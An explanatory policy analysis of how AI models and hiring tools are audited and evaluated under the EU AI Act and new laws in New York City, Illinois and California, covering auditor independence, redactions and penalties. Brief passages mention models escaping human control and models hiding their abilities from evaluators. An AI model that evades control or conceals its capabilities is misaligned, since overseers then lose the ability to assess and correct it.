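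A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

On 24 August the AI Office sent model companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests are a milder step than an evaluation, but incomplete answers could give the AI Office grounds for one.

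In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He warned that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would change a company's behaviour far more than an unfavourable audit would, but the Commission would need strong evidence to defend it in court.

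### What a buyer can see

A company can meet all its duties under the Act while showing the public very little of the evidence.

| Check | What the public can see | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | CE marking, the company's declaration and usually an entry in an EU database | The company's own claim that the product complies |
| Notified body | CE marking with the body's identification number, and often a certificate | An outsider's judgement of the product for its stated purpose |
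| External evaluation under the Code | Sometimes a summary from the company or a report from the evaluator | Systemic risks, such as help with making weapons |
| Commission evaluation | Possibly nothing | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks |

A hospital can give a notified body's certificate considerable weight if it uses the software for the certified purpose. But the Act sets no accuracy rate that every product must reach, and the hospital's patients may differ from those in the tests, so the hospital should still compare the software's answers with its own doctors' on a sample of scans.

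An employer who buys a self-assessed recruitment tool must rely on the maker's claim that it complies. The maker is legally responsible for that claim and must supply instructions that give the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The employer could ask for an independent test of those figures before signing the contract, though a large employer will probably get one more easily than a small one.

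External evaluations under the Code are little help in choosing an everyday chatbot. An evaluator may find that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, but never test its answers about medicine doses or voting deadlines. The company sends its full safety report to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

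Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation of a model, so buyers may never learn that the model passed. By contrast, if the AI Office formally decides that a finished AI system under its supervision breaks the Act, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies may get clearer publication rights. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on this kind of evaluation. The workshop's questions include when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state how any redactions affect its conclusions. The AI Office would do well to require such a statement.

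## What do the new American audit laws require?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an outside audit of a hiring tool before an employer may use it. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool's maker could assess it alone. Illinois and California passed broader laws in 2026. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, while California will regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one.

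### What happened in New York City

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything the audit covers. They disqualify anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor can take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

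Employers must post a summary of the audit results on their websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that thinks its recruiters have the final say doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders can't tell it apart from one that is ignoring the law.

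The city agency responsible for enforcement mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had received only two in two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

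### Who must have an audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. These companies must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then notice if a company on the list doesn't publish an audit. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring tools.

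From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control. The definition excludes harms such as a chatbot giving thousands of voters the wrong deadline.

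### What the Illinois auditor must report

The developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois statute limits the audit to the section containing the rules on the framework, the reports that accompany new models and the developer's public statements about risk, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the act's obligations in general. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

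The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It should disclose who did the work, the methods and information they used, and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report, as Brundage and colleagues suggested.

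The auditor's main criteria will come from the company. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. EY similarly relied on a company's own criteria under the Digital Services Act when it applied Facebook's definition of "frequently".

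The audit also goes beyond the company's own standards, because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, so it could catch a public summary that sounds much more confident than the private document, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. Most differences in wording probably won't be serious enough to break the law, but the auditor can at least tell readers about them.

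### Conflicts of interest in Illinois

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. There is no limit on how many years one firm can keep the job, no waiting period for staff who move between the two companies, and no explicit ban on consulting work.

The act also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but a large commercial contract might not. If Anthropic hired Accenture as its Illinois auditor, for example, the two companies could argue that their commercial ties didn't count because neither owned part of the other. The attorney general, who enforces the act, should settle the question before 2028.

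The competence rule is also loose. An auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. That could work well if the specialists design the tests and the accountants check the records, but less well if the specialists have little say in the conclusion.

The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Without notes, auditors will struggle to compare hundreds of documents, and later reviewers will struggle to check their work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers added protocols for protecting proprietary information, and clarified what audits should include, after several groups, including Anthropic, raised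 concerns. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in security, but it was also helping to shape the conditions of its own audits.

### Does the state see the full report?

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. Law firms differ on what the developer must send to the state. Cooley (2026) wrote that it must provide "the audit report" to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Levi and colleagues wrote that the state gets the redacted copy, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) added that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one.

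The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. It requires the developer to send "a copy of the redacted report" to both offices. A separate clause lets them ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". The confusion may come from a third clause, which exempts any unredacted version "in the possession of" either office from public records requests. An office might have a full copy because a company volunteered it, for example, but the clause doesn't entitle the state to demand one.

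Illinois officials will therefore normally see no more of the audit than the public does, so the attorney general has to decide whether to sue a developer without seeing what the developer removed. The European Commission, by contrast, gets the complete version of a Digital Services Act audit.

The state still has some power over redactions. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years after that. If the attorney general sued over an improper redaction, a court could probably order the company to produce the full text. But officials would first need a reason to suspect the redaction was improper, and the auditor can't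 easily give them one, because the company redacts the report after the auditor has finished.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the largest developers earn far more. Private citizens can't sue under the act. A company may worry more about an embarrassing published finding than about the fine, which is another reason to watch what it redacts.

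### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One concerns organisations that want the state to recognise their expertise, and the other covers a wider group of AI auditors.

*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a status called "independent verification organization", or IVO. California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

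The act explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, so the scheme is voluntary for AI companies. It is also narrower than its sponsors first wanted. As late as July, the bill would have created a commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it. Under the final version, the agency instead identifies existing standards and uses them to judge the evaluators.

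The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The agency has until that same day to open the registry. If it waited until then, auditors would have to stop work until it processed their applications, so it should open the registry months earlier.

To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits under, its certifications and the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The act sets no examination and no minimum experience. It does have rules on how registered auditors behave:

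- They can't audit anything they materially helped to design, develop or run.
- They can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit.
- Nobody working on an audit may look for a job with the client until their part in it is over.
- They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

Legislators weakened one of these rules before enactment. The 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor can start work for the client the day after the audit, provided the two didn't discuss the job during it. Such a discussion is hard to prove, and an auditor who hopes for a job can be lenient without mentioning it.

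The auditor's report must disclose anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is one of the best rules in either law, since it would stop a client from keeping limits on the audit out of the report. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it. The registry will list the auditor's name but not the findings.

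### Does California's ban cover product tests?

The definition of a covered audit determines whether a group that tests chatbots without permission will have to register. A covered audit is one conducted "to assess internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or ...", if those controls, processes or systems are "necessary for compliance with state law".

An ordinary product test that nobody commissioned doesn't fit this definition. Someone who asks a chatbot 500 questions about medicine doses and publishes the error rate is measuring the chatbot's answers, not the company's internal controls. The rest of the act is also written for auditors with a client who pays for the work and receives a report.

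A test of something that state law requires is the difficult case. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include giving them contact details for crisis services. Suppose a campaign group poses as such a user in 50 conversations and reports that the chatbot gave no crisis contact details in 12 of them. The group has tested how the product behaves, but the company's lawyer could argue that the group has also assessed a "system" that the law requires.

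That argument should fail because the word "internal" most naturally applies to the processes and systems as well as the controls, and the group never saw how the company designed or ran its protocol. A law that made people register before publishing research on a chatbot would also face a serious free-speech challenge. Still, the 2025 draft was clearer because it covered only audits carried out under a statute that required an independent audit, which would have excluded this group. The agency can write regulations and should use them to exclude uncommissioned tests explicitly. Until then, testers can reduce the risk by reporting what the chatbot did and not offering a "compliance audit".

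Evaluators who work inside companies are more likely to need to register. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as Illinois will. If METR examined whether Anthropic's internal controls followed that framework, it would probably be conducting a covered audit, even if it charged no fee. An auditor that Anthropic hired to comply with Illinois law might also have to register in California, because both states' laws would require the same controls.

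### Virginia, Congress and the Assure Act

Other governments are considering whether to license auditors. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which requires state officials to study the feasibility and likely effects of a system of IVOs but doesn't create one, according to DLA Piper.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it, which goes beyond the Illinois audit. The centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

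Anthropic's own proposal, published that month, calls for independent evaluators to review a developer's risk report and publish their views on whether its redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Illinois doesn't require this. The proposal would also let evaluators publish their concerns freely as long as they protected confidential information. That exception could be large, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

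California also has a newer proposal, the Assure Act, which dates from December 2026 and is not law.

| Law or proposal | Must companies have an audit? | What the public can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly, for covered hiring tools | A summary on the employer's website | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for the largest developers | A summary and a redacted report | Signed; audits from 2028 |
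| California, SB 813 | No | The state's criteria for IVOs | Signed; criteria due by 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | No | Details of registered auditors | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Virginia, SB 384 | No | Nothing about particular products | Enacted; study only |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year, for large developers | Periodic summaries of findings across companies | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

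Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and also requires independent audits.

### Are there enough auditors?

Critics argue that these laws come too early. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object that Illinois requires an audit from a profession "that does not exist". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's registry on similar grounds, arguing in its *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025) that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. It preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems.

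The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which would face more audits, and EY, which could sell them. Its description of the field is largely fair. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, but accountants have no equivalent standards for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Supporters reply that the shortage is a reason to act. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that backed the registry, expects people to move into auditing once there is a market for it. In a letter opposing the registry, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that nobody held AI auditors to professional rules. The Assembly committee took this as a sign that the state needed to create some.

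The supporters are right about the part of the job that resembles ordinary assurance, because accountants already know how to check whether a company followed its written procedures. This is most of what Illinois requires. The delay until 2028 also gives auditors time to train. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then, which would give auditors practice, although the public would probably not see the results.

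The critics have a stronger case on the technical judgements. A new market can attract consultants faster than it can produce people who know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Impact assessments wouldn't fix this, because they leave outsiders relying on the company's own account. For the first few years, an Illinois auditor's finding that a company broke its framework deserves more weight than any general statement that its models are safe.

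Trade groups also worried that each state would write its own standards. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, and the Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could understand AI in every industry. California addressed much of this criticism by dropping the commission. The agency must instead consider existing national and international standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

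### What is a registration number worth?

Registration could make an auditor look better than it is. A Chamber of Commerce representative warned at a 2025 hearing that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

The enacted law makes this worry more serious in one respect, because it requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. The state must say on its own website that registration is not an endorsement, but a client may see the number in a brochure and never visit the website. Requiring the disclaimer beside the number would cost auditors almost nothing.

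Supporters can reply that the registry is meant to make auditors accountable. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. The registry's value therefore depends on whether the agency follows up complaints. New York City has never had a comparable list of the people who audit hiring tools, but its experience shows how little a law achieves if the agency mostly waits for complaints.

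Follow-up costs money, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A Big Four firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might not. The agency could charge small auditors less, or the state could pay part of the cost, to avoid driving out the auditors with the fewest commercial ties.

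Licensing would deal with unearned credibility more directly, because a regulator would test auditors before letting them work. But it would also let the regulator keep critics out and favour established firms. California has roughly combined the two approaches, with basic registration for everyone who does covered audits and a harder test for those who want IVO status. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the public understands the difference between registration and IVO status.

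### Could a clean audit shield a company?

SB 813 was originally much more generous to AI companies. Under the 2025 draft, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems. A company sued over an injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called this an "immunity shield" and argued that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the losses.

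The certifiers would also have had a conflict of interest. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and is one of AVERI's donors, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to qualify. Companies would have paid certifiers for a valuable legal protection, giving certifiers the same reason to be lenient that credit rating agencies had before 2008.

One argument for giving audited companies some legal benefit is that they need a reason to pay for voluntary audits, and protection from lawsuits is a strong one. Legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption that a certified company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could have tried to disprove, and then dropped the presumption too. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

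The final rule is much fairer, because a court can consider what the auditor examined. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose for a child, an audit of the company's cybersecurity should carry no weight. An audit can also help the injured person. Cooley warns developers that findings may become evidence against them, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court.

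That advice points to a remaining problem with voluntary audits. A company can commission one to show a jury if it expects a good result, and otherwise decline to have one or try to keep it privileged. Juries in California would then see mostly favourable audits. Illinois partly avoids this by requiring every large developer to have an audit and publish at least part of it, whatever the auditor finds.
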